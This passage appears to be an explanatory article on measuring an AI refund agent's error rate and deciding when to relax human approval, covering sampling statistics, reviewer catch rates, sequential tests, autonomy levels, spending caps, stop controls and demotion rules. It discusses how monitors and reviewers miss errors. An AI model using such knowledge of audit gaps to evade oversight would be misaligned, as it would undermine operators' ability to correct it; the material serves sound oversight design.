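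Automation bias can also inflate agreement. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews medical studies in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when an AI's suggestion was wrong, and in which wrong advice misled even doctors with training in AI. So agreement in shadow running, where the agent and the reviewer decide independently, is stronger evidence than approval of a proposal the reviewer has already read. The same caution applies to physician agreement figures, such as those from Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals.

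The record also becomes misleading once the shop reviews only the hard cases. Suppose a reviewer checks the riskiest 160 of each day's 1,000 requests and finds eight errors, or 5%. That rate doesn't describe the other 840 requests. It can also rise while the agent stays the same, because the shop has become better at picking out risky requests.

The shop therefore always has to review a random sample of the rest. If the reviewer also checks 20 of the 840 each day, the shop will have 400 random cases after 20 working days. If four are wrong, the agent is making about eight mistakes a day among requests that nobody would otherwise have reviewed. Together with the eight in the risky group, that is 16 in 1,000, just under the rate at which perfect review of every request would pay for itself. (How far to trust an estimate based on four mistakes is a separate calculation.)

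Software should draw the sample, and the sample should include requests that the agent refused, because a customer who was wrongly turned away will never appear in a queue of proposed payments. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already work like this. A model scores the agent's outputs, experts check the low-confidence ones, and the team also checks a random share of the high-confidence ones.

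### Random comparison and later outcomes

None of this evidence shows what would happen if the agent replaced the current arrangement. To find out, the shop could randomly split customers into two groups, with the agent acting alone for one and a person approving refunds for the other. Apart from how refunds are handled, the groups would differ only by chance, so a difference in losses would probably come from the arrangement. The shop should assign customers rather than requests, because otherwise someone who asks twice could end up in both groups.

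Breast cancer screening offers a good model. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI support. The AI sorted the scans for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. According to Sánchez, this reduced the reading workload by 44%.

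The researchers judged the AI by the number of interval cancers, not by whether radiologists agreed with it. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one, so they reveal mistakes that everyone missed at the time.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
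| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance that AI support would pass if the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a range of uncertainty from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI support passed. The trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Sánchez adds that it didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many women received treatment for cancers that would never have harmed them.

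A screening tool is much simpler than an agent. The software scored and marked images, but at least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial is evidence for reducing human reading, not for ending it. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, compared AI alone with two radiologists. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI found 0.98 times as many cancers as the two radiologists, which was within the trial's margin. But even an AI that reads scans alone only produces a finding for doctors to act on, whereas an agent takes a series of actions, some of them irreversible. Unlike tumours, customers can also change their claims when they learn what the agent accepts.

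A shop also has less time than the Swedish trial, which enrolled its first women in April 2021 and reported its final results in January 2026. If it waited that long, its evidence would be about an agent it had replaced years before. It needs outcomes within weeks, and it has to repeat the comparison after major changes.

The result also depends on which outcome the shop compares. An agent that paid every claim would probably score best on customer satisfaction. Better measures include disputed card payments, repeat claims and the condition of returned goods. The shop could also pay to have a random sample of refunded kettles sent back for inspection, because customers who receive money by mistake rarely mention it.

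Some outcomes are slow to appear. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues has an AI agent for insurance that gets feedback only through events such as financial losses or delays in approving patients' care. A comparison group is also needed to tell whether the agent caused a change in outcomes. If the number of bad refunds falls in January after an agent takes over, the reason may be that the Christmas returns have ended.

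### What standard the agent should meet

No amount of testing can show that an agent will never make an error, and people make errors too. In a trial that Sánchez describes, an AI system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its readings. It met targets that the researchers had set in advance with US regulators' requirements in mind, though it missed about one case in eight. Requiring zero failures makes more sense for a few specific actions that code can prevent, such as paying more than $200. Hsu and colleagues similarly withhold approval from an agent that fails a critical safety test, however well it performs on average.

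A more realistic standard is that the agent should make fewer errors than people do. A careful expert with plenty of time will do better than a tired employee late on a Friday, so the fair comparison is with whatever the company would otherwise use. In the Swedish trial, that was ordinary reading by two radiologists. Only 39% of the deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey had been compared with people or other software, and 26% of respondents said no meaningful baseline existed. A baseline can be hard to establish because an agent may replace a mixture of people and older software that nobody has ever measured as a whole.

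The company also has to measure how well people perform with the AI, because it can't work this out from how each performs alone. In one trial of diagnostic reasoning that Sánchez reviews, doctors scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This shows that adding a person can lower a score, but the cases were written exercises, so it doesn't show that the model should replace the doctors.

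Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. Suppose the errors from the shop's day of shadow running break down as follows, with each wrong payment still costing the shop $60 and each wrong refusal $10:

| | Agent | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong refusals | 4 | 20 |
| Total errors | 28 | 32 |
| Cost of errors to the shop | $1,480 | $920 |
| Cost including the $60 each wrongly refused customer loses | $1,720 | $2,120 |

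The agent makes fewer errors than the employees, but its errors cost the shop more. If customers' losses are also counted, the agent's errors do less harm. Employees' time adds about $1,000 a day to the cost of using them, so the agent is cheaper for the shop whether or not it counts customers' losses. A reviewer to approve the agent's decisions would also cost $1,000 a day, and would save the shop money only by catching at least about 70% of the wrong payments.

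Total harm seems the best of these standards, because it accounts for how large each mistake is and who bears it. It is also the easiest to manipulate, since somebody has to decide what a wrongly refused customer's loss is worth. The shop should set those values before it sees the results, as the Swedish researchers did with their 20% margin. Otherwise, a manager who wants to stop paying reviewers can choose whichever row of the table favours the agent.

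## How many reviewed cases are enough

Suppose the shop carefully checks 250 randomly chosen refund decisions by the agent and finds no mistakes. The agent may still make mistakes, because an agent that gets a few decisions in every thousand wrong will often get 250 in a row right. The shop needs to know how high the error rate could be, given that record.

### When nobody finds an error

Let e be the agent's error rate. If the cases are independent, so that a mistake in one makes a mistake in another no more or less likely, the chance of n correct cases in a row is (1 − e)^n. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a clean record of that length would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

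(1 − e)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − e) ≈ −3. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so the limit is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have had more than 30 patients without a particular complication. For smaller samples, solving the equation exactly is better. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, gives a limit of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure, while 3/n would give 15%.

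For 250 clean cases, the limit is 1.2%, or 12 wrong refunds a day. The shop has no evidence that the agent makes 12 mistakes a day, but it hasn't ruled that out. If the true rate were above 1.2%, fewer than one sample in 20 would have no mistakes. A shop that wants 99% confidence can use 4.6/n instead.

| Error rate the shop wants to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time if the shop reviews all 1,000 requests a day | Time for one person reviewing 180 a day |
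|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 60 | 179 | Less than a day | 1 day |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 3 days | 17 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 300 days | More than 6 working years |

Perfect review breaks even when the agent makes a mistake in one of every 60 cases. One person could therefore show in a day that reviewing every case costs more than it saves, if the agent made no mistakes in the cases checked and the person would have caught any.

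### When there are a few errors

Requiring a perfect record would reject many good agents. An agent that gets one refund in 2,000 wrong has half the error rate that a 0.1% target allows, but only a 22% chance of handling 3,000 cases without an error.

If the shop finds k errors, the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer errors would have a 5% chance. The equation adds up the chance of each possible count:

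sum, for i from 0 to k, of C(n, i) × e^i × (1 − e)^(n − i) = 0.05

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases from n. In most spreadsheets, BETA.INV(0.95, k + 1, n − k) gives the answer. A good shortcut for low error rates is to replace the 3 in 3/n with a larger number:

| Errors found | Number to divide by n | Limit after 1,000 cases | Cases needed to rule out 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.30% | About 600 |
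| 1 | 4.7 | 0.47% | About 950 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 0.63% | About 1,260 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 1.05% | About 2,100 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 1.69% | About 3,400 |

*CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same calculation to software that controls a simulated robot. To rule out a 5% failure rate with 90% confidence, a tester needs 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails, or 306 if ten fail.

In the shop's sample of 400 requests that nobody would otherwise have reviewed, 4 were wrong. The 95% upper limit on that error rate is 2.3%, or 19 mistakes among the 840 such requests each day, and the matching lower limit is about three mistakes. Adding the eight mistakes a day in the risky group gives a total of between 11 and 27 per 1,000 requests. Review breaks even at about 17, so the shop can't tell whether its total is above or below that point.

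Under *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents after changes, an agent passes if the whole range is on the right side of the threshold, fails if the whole range is on the wrong side, and is otherwise "inconclusive". In one of its examples, 50 trials were too few to confirm that an agent succeeded at least 85% of the time.

More data would narrow the shop's estimate only slowly. If it found 20 errors in 2,000 random cases, the total would still be between 14 and 20 in 1,000. But reviewing everything and reviewing nothing cost nearly the same this close to the break-even rate, so the wrong choice would cost at most about $200 a day. The shop could reasonably stop collecting evidence at that point and choose on other grounds.

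### Correcting for errors that reviewers miss

These limits assume that the shop notices every error in the cases it checks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial with no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and for how long. A refund that looks correct today may prove wrong when the returned parcel arrives empty, so the shop should leave very recent cases out of its count.

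If reviewers catch a share d of the errors and never reject a good refund, the true error rate is the correction rate divided by d. Suppose they correct 0.5% of refunds and catch 13.6% of errors. The true rate is then 0.005 / 0.136, or about 3.7%, which is 37 wrong refunds a day instead of five. The 13.6% is only illustrative, because it comes from an Anthropic experiment in which testers reviewed dangerous computer commands, not refunds.

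A clean record from the same reviewers is also much weaker evidence. The upper limit on the error rate becomes 3 / (n × d), which would be 8.8% after 250 clean cases.

Reviewers also reject some good refunds. If they do so at rate f, and r is the share of all refunds they reject, the full correction is:

true error rate = (r − f) / (d − f)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to correct the scores that one model gives another. When errors are rare, the result depends heavily on f. If the reviewers above reject one good refund in 1,000, the estimate falls from 3.7% to 3.0%. If they reject 5 in 1,000, it falls to zero, because mistakes by the reviewers would account for all the rejections. To avoid this, the shop can have a second person check each rejection, which at 0.5% means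 five cases a day. Once it removes the mistaken rejections, it can go back to dividing by d.

The catch rate is itself an estimate, and Lee and colleagues include its uncertainty in the final range, so better reviewers also give the shop a more precise error rate. Suppose reviewers correct 50 of 10,000 refunds, and all 50 corrections are right. If they caught 60 of 100 inserted test errors, Lee and colleagues' formula (without its small-sample adjustments) gives a true error rate of 0.8%, with a range of 0.6% to 1.1%. If they caught only 14, the estimate is 3.6%, with a range of 1.6% to 5.6%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak.

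Inserting more test errors narrows the range, but it doesn't fix the estimate if the test errors are easier to spot than the agent's real ones. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes this point about a correction that used one set of cases to adjust the results for another. If the shop's reviewers catch 60% of the inserted errors but only 30% of the real ones, the true error rate is twice the estimate, however many test errors the shop inserts.

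An error count can't be corrected if the checker that produced it can't detect the errors. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automated quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human review found 23 defects. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule, so its count would have stayed at zero whatever the agent's true defect rate was. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judging model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate didn't use them.

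### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

The shop can also estimate its missed errors by having two people check the same refunds separately. Suppose Ana finds 20 errors, Ben finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Ana found 10 of Ben's 15, so she seems to catch about two-thirds of errors. Her 20 would then be two-thirds of the total, which makes the total 30:

total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different errors, so they probably both missed about five. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. With 8 errors in common instead of 10, the estimated total would be 37 or 38, and with 12 it would be 25.

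*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applies the formula to two lists of deaths and sets out the conditions the formula requires. For the shop, these conditions mean that Ana and Ben must check the same set of refunds without influencing each other, the shop must match their findings correctly, and every error must be equally easy to find.

Errors are rarely equally easy to find. If the batch also contained 20 refunds based on photos that neither Ana nor Ben could tell were forged, their lists would not change. The estimate would still be 30, but the true number of errors would be 50.

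Anthropic's experiment provides a test of the formula because the true number of dangerous commands was known. The human testers blocked 143, the automated checker blocked 937, and 137 were on both lists. The formula gives a total of 978, which implies that 35 were on neither list. The true total was 1,053, and 110 were on neither list.

The same bias appears in other fields. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the estimate is too low when a case on one list is more likely to be on the other, and recommends at least three sources. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial.

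The shop should therefore treat the result as a minimum, but it can still be a useful warning. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two people labelled the same 80 conversations. The first flagged 15 as defective and the second flagged 9, including 8 that the first had also flagged. The formula gives an estimate of about 17 defective conversations, nearly twice as many as the second person found.

### Checking every day and stopping at a good moment

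A shop eager to stop paying reviewers may check the record every evening and stop as soon as it looks good enough. The 95% limit doesn't account for this repeated checking. An agent that gets one refund in 60 wrong has only a 5% chance of getting the first 179 right. But if the shop restarts the count after each error and waits for 179 correct refunds in a row, it will eventually see them. On average this takes about 1,150 cases, or a little over six days for one reviewer. An agent with a 3% error rate would also pass, after about 43 days on average.

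The simplest remedy is to decide before starting how many cases to review and how many errors to allow. If the shop wants five chances to stop early, it can set the five dates in advance and require 99% confidence on each. The chance of passing a bad agent on at least one of those dates is then at most 5%. But the agent needs about 275 cases without an error to pass, instead of 179.

A sequential test lets the shop look after every case. Suppose it wants to distinguish an agent that gets one refund in 60 wrong from one that gets 0.5% wrong. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each refund:

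- If the refund is right, multiply the score by 0.995 / 0.9833, or about 1.012.
- If the refund is wrong, multiply it by 0.005 / 0.0167, or 0.3.
- If the score reaches 20, conclude that the error rate is below one in 60.

Each multiplier is the probability of that result from the better agent divided by its probability from the worse one. For an agent that gets exactly one in 60 wrong, the gains and losses balance, so the expected score stays at 1. Because the score also can't be negative, it has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the shop checks it, and the chance is even smaller for a worse agent.

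An agent that made no errors would pass after 254 refunds, and each error would add about 100 more. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would need about 520 on average. Even with no errors, the test needs more refunds than the fixed sample of 179, but a single error doesn't end it.

*Physical AI* describes a sequential test for comparing ways of controlling robots. The test needed up to 32% fewer trials than other methods with the same accuracy. If the shop wants a range for the error rate rather than a yes or no, it can use a confidence sequence, which updates the range after each case. The ranges are wide enough that there is a 95% chance they all contain the true rate.

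### Related cases

Ten refunds for the same faulty kettle amount to fewer than ten independent tests, because the agent will probably get them all right if it interprets the kettle's warranty correctly and may get them all wrong otherwise.

Suppose the shop saves effort by picking 25 products and checking ten refunds for each. If the agent always gets a product's refunds all right or all wrong, the shop has only 25 independent results, and a clean record is consistent with an error rate of up to 11.3% instead of 1.2%. If results within a group are only partly alike, the effective number of cases is n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ), where n is the number of cases reviewed, m is the size of each group, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. With ρ at 0.2, the 250 refunds count as about 89 independent cases, and the upper limit on the error rate is about 3.3%.

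*From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) compared an agent with and without extra reliability software, in 36 attempts each. It reports no significance test, partly because those attempts covered only 12 tasks. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 65,704 pairs of comments on 82 scientific papers. To account for related pairs, it calculated its uncertainty ranges by repeatedly drawing whole papers at random instead of single pairs. The shop could do the same with products or customers.

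Drawing individual refunds at random from a whole month avoids this problem for that month. But no sample can cover a cause that hasn't appeared yet, such as a supplier changing its warranty next month.

A thief's repeated attempts are also related, because the thief may keep what worked last time. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a published safety test in which an AI agent failed all ten tries at each of the four steps in a task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, those 40 failures show, with 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 185 attempts. If the agent keeps the steps it has passed, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both results assume that no hidden cause links the attempts.

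Someone trying to get past the shop's identity, order and photo checks is in a similar position. The same checks will protect the shop better if a rejected claimant has to start again from the first one.

### Errors of unequal cost

The 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the number of errors but not on the money lost. After 250 clean cases, that bound is 12 wrong refunds a day, which could cost $720 if they were of average size or $2,400 if they were all for $200. The shop can calculate that worst case only because the orchestrator blocks larger payments.

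Rare categories need their own samples. Refunds to new cards are 2% of the shop's requests, so a random sample of 250 would contain about five of them. Even if all five were correct, the error rate for these refunds could be as high as 45%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that researchers can apply the rule of three separately to groups by age or sex. The shop already reviews every refund to a new card, so it would have 300 cases after 15 days. If none were wrong, the upper limit on the error rate would be 1%, provided the reviewers caught every error.

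The more categories a shop tests, the more likely it is that at least one will pass when it should fail. If the agent makes too many errors in all 20 categories, and each test has a 5% chance of missing this, one category will pass wrongly on average. The shop can require a higher level of confidence for each category, or test separately only the few categories where a mistake would be expensive.

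### Harms too rare to test for

To rule out an error that happens once in 100,000 refunds, the shop would have to review every request for 300 days and find no such error. If its reviewers catch 13.6% of errors, that would take about six years. For an agent that renews prescriptions, ruling out a fatal mistake that happens once in 1.6 million renewals would take 4.8 million renewals without one. At 1,000 a day, that is 13 years, and the company would have replaced the agent many times by then.

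So for rare and severe harms, a company has to rely on hard limits. A daily cap of $70,000 on refunds works the same way whether the agent goes badly wrong once a year or once a century. The cap is also much easier to test because ordinary code should give the same answer each time. Staff can read the rule, propose payments just below and just above the cap, and check what the orchestrator does.

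Hsu and colleagues reason similarly about bank agents that act without approval. They argue that the important question is whether the system's design limits the damage, since nobody is there to step in. A clean record of a few thousand cases is no reason to remove the other checks if code can't block a severe harm, such as a prescription that looks ordinary but is wrong for a particular patient.

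### When the evidence expires

A record describes one version of the agent and the requests it received. Hsu and colleagues propose that each claim about an agent's reliability should have an end date and a list of changes that cancel it or require a partial retest. They also mention a stricter option, in which the claim lapses after a set number of days unless someone confirms it with fresh evidence.

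| Change | What the shop can still use |
|---|---|
| New model | The old cases and their correct answers, but not the old error rate |
| Edited prompt, or a new rule in memory | Results for requests that the edit can't affect, after a test that it doesn't |
| New tool or higher spending limit | Results for the old actions, if the agent handles them as before |
| New mix of customers or products | Error rates within each category |

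A change in the mix of requests can raise the error rate even if the agent stays the same. Suppose the agent gets 2% of refunds for electronics wrong and 0.5% of the rest. If electronics are 10% of requests, the overall error rate is 0.65%. If they rise to 40% after Christmas, it becomes 1.1%. The shop can calculate this in advance if it has counted errors separately for each kind of request, but not if customers start making kinds of claims it has never seen.

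Weber and Taneja give a small example of this from their own system. When they moved its requests to a new topic, its average quality score fell only from 0.957 to 0.930, but its score for giving a clear and realistic next step fell to 0.770. These numbers are rough because another model did the scoring, on about 40 requests. Still, a team that tracked only the average might have missed the problem.

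Discarding all the old evidence after every update would be wasteful. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when researchers have seen no errors, they should combine the new data with what they already know. One way to do this is to count each old case as a fraction of a new one.

Suppose the old version made 10 errors in 4,000 refunds, and a new version has made none in 300. The shop could treat the old record in several ways:

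| Weight on each old case | Combined record | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 errors in 300 | 1.0% |
| One-tenth | 1 error in 700 | 0.68% |
| Full | 10 errors in 4,300 | 0.39% |

The right weight depends on how similar the two versions are, which the shop may not know. A weight of one-tenth might suit a small change to the prompt, but zero is safer if the model has changed. The shop should choose the weight before it sees the new results. It should also report the 1.0% limit, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the old agent.

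The old cases are more reusable than the old error rate. The shop can run the new version on the same 4,000 requests without making any payments. If the new version decides 3,950 of them as the old one did, staff already know whether those decisions are right and need to judge only the other 50. They would still need a new sample of live requests to cover what the old cases leave out.

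## Widening an agent's autonomy, auditing it and taking autonomy back

An agent's good record on lost parcels shows very little about how it handles warranty claims. When the shop has enough evidence to let the agent issue one kind of refund without approval, it should still have people approve the others. It also needs a way to notice later mistakes, and people who can take the work back from the agent.

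### Releasing one skill at a time

A skill is one kind of action on one kind of case, such as refunding a lost parcel. Each skill can go through four stages, much as Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals goes through phases:

| Stage | What the agent does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | Proposes a decision and writes a reply | An employee decides the case and makes any payment |
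| Action after approval | Prepares the payment and waits | A reviewer approves or rejects each payment |
| Action with later review | Pays at once | A reviewer reads every case within a day |
| Action with sampled audits | Pays at once | A reviewer reads a random sample |

Reviewing every case after the agent acts takes as much work as approving every case beforehand, so it makes sense only as a short trial. The trial shows how customers behave when the agent pays them directly, and a fault can run for only about a day before someone reads the cases.

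The same agent can be at different stages for different tasks. The shop might audit a sample of refunds for lost parcels, review every refund for damaged goods the next day, and approve each warranty refund in advance. Refunds to a new card might always need approval.

The orchestrator then has to sort each case under the right skill. If the model does the sorting, it could label a warranty claim as damage and pay it without approval. It is safer to sort by facts in the shop's records, such as the courier's delivery status, and to use the stricter stage when the records leave any doubt.

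### Two formal schemes

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work, with help from the agent on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over its tasks |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
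| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and resolves problems that the agent can't |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs, and can only switch the agent off |

Autonomy can be treated as a design choice, separate from ability. A capable agent can be given little autonomy, and a weaker one can be given a lot if its task is simple enough.

The scale is too coarse for the shop's decision. An agent that needs approval for every refund seems to be at level 4, but so does one that needs approval only for refunds above $100. The shop could stop reviewing most of its refunds without changing the agent's level.

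Feng, McDonald and Zhang also propose autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. To get one, the developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent stays at or below that level. That body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would need to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment. The certificate could show that a refund agent stops for approval when it should, but not that its refunds are correct.

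One proposed way to find an agent's level is to run it on a set of tasks without help, then add more help in each round until it reaches a chosen success rate. But this measures how much help the agent needs, which depends on its ability. The result also depends heavily on the success rate chosen. If that rate were 95%, an agent that got one refund in 20 wrong would count as level 5, even though the shop would lose $3,000 a day by leaving it alone.

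The paper reports no test of the levels, the certificates or the evaluation. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts the five levels. That suggests the levels are useful for describing agents, but it isn't a test of them.

Weber and Taneja focus more on how an agent moves between levels. In their Digital Apprentice scheme, each skill has one of four tiers: observing people, writing drafts in isolation, proposing actions for approval, and acting independently. A person can authorise the move from observing to drafting after a set number of sessions. Later promotions depend on the correction rate over a "window", a fixed number of consecutive outputs. The rate must be below a set limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the company can score quality reliably, enough of the outputs must also pass. A person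 must then authorise the promotion, and the software must record it. Demotion is automatic when the correction rate rises too high or the agent's requests become too unfamiliar.

The requirement to improve means a faultless agent would never qualify for promotion, because an agent with no corrections three windows ago can't do better than zero. A low limit on errors is enough on its own. Once a skill runs independently, the correction rate covers only the cases that somebody still checks, so the automatic demotion depends on continued audits or on another model's scores.

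Weber and Taneja's small pilot measured the quality of the agent's answers but didn't promote or demote any skill, so the part of this scheme that matters most to the shop is also untested.

Researchers, developers and officials met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on AI safety priorities. They recommended using data on an agent's performance to decide when to relax approval, so that agents earn autonomy instead of having it by default. They acknowledged that regulation has not yet caught up with this approach. For now, each company has to decide for itself what numbers justify relaxing approval.

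### A promotion rule for refunds

Suppose the shop handles 300 requests a day about damaged goods, and wants to stop approving those refunds when they are for $100 or less. It could require all of the following:

1. Experienced staff recheck 1,000 random decisions made since the last change to the agent, and find no more than four wrong payments.
2. The same staff catch at least 70 of 100 inserted errors.
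3. No payment went to anyone other than the customer who placed the order.
4. Staff have tested the spending limits and the stop control.
5. The head of customer service signs the decision, and doesn't also manage the agent's developers.

One person could do the rechecking in about six working days. With four errors in 1,000, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 0.9%. Catching 70 of 100 inserted errors suggests a true catch rate of at least 60%. If the staff did miss 40% of the agent's errors, the limit would rise to about 1.5%, which is still below the one in 60 at which perfect review pays for itself. (This assumes that the refunds average $60, like the shop's others, and that the inserted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.)

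The rule is good at keeping out bad agents. If the staff noticed every error, an agent that got 1% of these refunds wrong would pass about 3% of the time. But an agent with an error rate of 0.5%, which is good enough, would pass just 44% of the time. Checking 2,000 decisions and allowing 12 errors would raise that agent's chance of passing to 79% while keeping the upper limit just under 1%. The shop should choose between the two versions in advance.

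After a promotion, the shop can let the agent pay a random 10% of eligible refunds for a week before letting it pay the rest. To move the skill from later review to sampled audits, the shop can apply the same rule to a new set of live cases that are at least 30 days old, because by then it will have found out about many of the disputed payments and empty return parcels.

### What replaces approval

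**Spending and rate limits.** The shop normally pays about $60,000 a day in refunds, so a daily cap of $70,000 leaves a little room. But an agent that wrongly paid $200 every second would reach that cap in under six minutes. An hourly cap of $6,000 would give staff time to respond. Limits for each customer, address and card would make it harder for one thief to use up the allowance. Hsu and colleagues include caps on amounts and speed among the controls a bank should document and test.

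If the orchestrator holds payments until the next morning, staff can cancel mistaken ones overnight without recovering any money. This delay is most useful when mistakes share a cause, since one person who notices the pattern can cancel all the affected payments. It doesn't help if nobody checks the held payments. Customers also have to wait, so the shop might delay only refunds over $50.

**Undo.** The shop can't easily take back a refund, but it can reverse many of the agent's other actions. If the agent changes a customer's address, the orchestrator should save the old one. The orchestrator should also link all the actions in the same case, so that staff who cancel a held refund can correct the stock record and the customer's account at the same time. The shop should test this on a real order before relying on it.

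Staff need a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the model obeying a message. For example, the orchestrator can reject all further payment calls, whatever the model outputs. Staff should also be able to slow the agent down, block one tool or require approval again for one skill, because they may hesitate to shut the agent down completely over a small worry. After any stop, somebody has to check for payments that the agent had started but not confirmed.

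**Complaints.** A customer whom the agent wrongly refused should be able to reach a person who can change the decision. The shop can count successful complaints for each skill as a further measure of the agent's errors, but complaints will reveal few wrong payments.

A sudden change in the requests may be worth investigating even before anyone finds an error. If the shop normally gets 50 warranty claims a day, the count should rarely exceed 71 by chance, so a day with 90 claims should be checked. The orchestrator can also raise an alert when more photos than usual are missing, when a new product appears, or when a supplier updates the model.

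### What a random audit can find

The shop receives 7,000 requests a week. Suppose the agent now handles them without approval, except for the cases reserved for people, and a reviewer audits 210 at random. The audit takes an hour a day and costs $210 a week, compared with $7,000 for reviewing everything.

If a fault affects a share s of cases, the chance that a sample of n includes at least one of them is

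1 − (1 − s)^n

For a fault that affects 1% of cases, this is 1 − 0.99^210, or 88%. For one that affects 0.1%, it is only 19%.

The reviewer also has to recognise the fault. If the reviewer recognises 60% of the faulty cases they see, the chances of finding at least one fall to 72% and 12%.

The reviewer has a 90% chance of sampling at least one case affected by the rarer fault within 11 weeks. By then the fault will have affected about 77 refunds and cost the shop about $4,600. To have the same chance within one week, the reviewer would have to check nearly 2,000 cases. Random audits are therefore good at finding common faults but slow to find rare ones. That delay is acceptable for $60 refunds, but not for a fault that could kill a patient.

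If lost parcels make up 5% of requests, the sample will include only about ten a week, so the shop may want to audit extra cases from newly promoted skills.

### A demotion rule

An error in the audit doesn't necessarily mean that anything has changed. An agent that normally gets 0.5% of cases wrong will average about one error in every 210. If a new fault adds another 1%, the average rises to about three. The shop has to decide how many errors should trigger a demotion:

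| Agent's error rate | Chance of three or more errors in 210 | Chance of four or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, as usual | 9% | 2% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 39% |
| 3% | 95% | 88% |

A limit of three would cause almost five false alarms a year, but it would detect the new fault much sooner than a limit of four. If a false alarm sends refunds for damaged goods back to approval for two days, it costs about $600 in review time. The shop might accept that and adopt this rule:

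- If an audit finds three or more errors in a week, the orchestrator returns the skills involved to approval.
- If any payment goes to the wrong person, or a spending limit fails, the orchestrator blocks all payments until someone finds the cause.
- If the model, the tools or the refund policy changes, the affected skills return to approval until staff have tested them again.
- A demoted skill must pass the promotion rule again, with a new signature.

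Demotion should be automatic because the people who would otherwise order it may be busy, away or reluctant to admit the promotion was a mistake. But software can't be relied on to explain the errors. Weber and Taneja distinguish three causes: the agent has got worse, the people directing it have changed how they work, or the standard for judging it has changed. For example, if the shop began requiring photos on Monday and the auditor applied the new rule to Sunday's cases, the agent would seem to have got worse overnight. In that case, the shop should correct the audit and restore the skill's autonomy without waiting for another 1,000 cases.

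The reviewer should also look at the reason for every error, even when the total number of errors is normal. A single mistaken refund for a product whose warranty changed last week may reveal a fault that would take months to show up in the error count.

### Taking over from the agent

A demotion is useful only if the shop still has people to do the work. If it has kept only one reviewer, who can check 180 requests a day, a full demotion would add 820 requests a day to the queue. After three days, almost 2,500 customers would be waiting, and the manager would be under pressure to switch the agent back on before anyone had found the fault.

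Hsu and colleagues classify agents partly by what happens when they can't continue. In their third tier (T3), the agent handles the whole task and hands it to a person if it runs into trouble. They consider this handover the main risk, because someone who has been watching a competent system may be inattentive and slow to respond when it suddenly needs help. In the highest tier (T4), the agent puts itself into a safe state and notifies a person afterwards. They argue that this can be safer than depending on a person who isn't ready.

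For refunds, a safe state is fairly simple. The orchestrator stops paying, keeps accepting requests and tells customers when to expect an answer, so nobody has to decide a difficult case within seconds. For an agent that renews prescriptions, a safe state also needs a pharmacist or doctor who is available in time.

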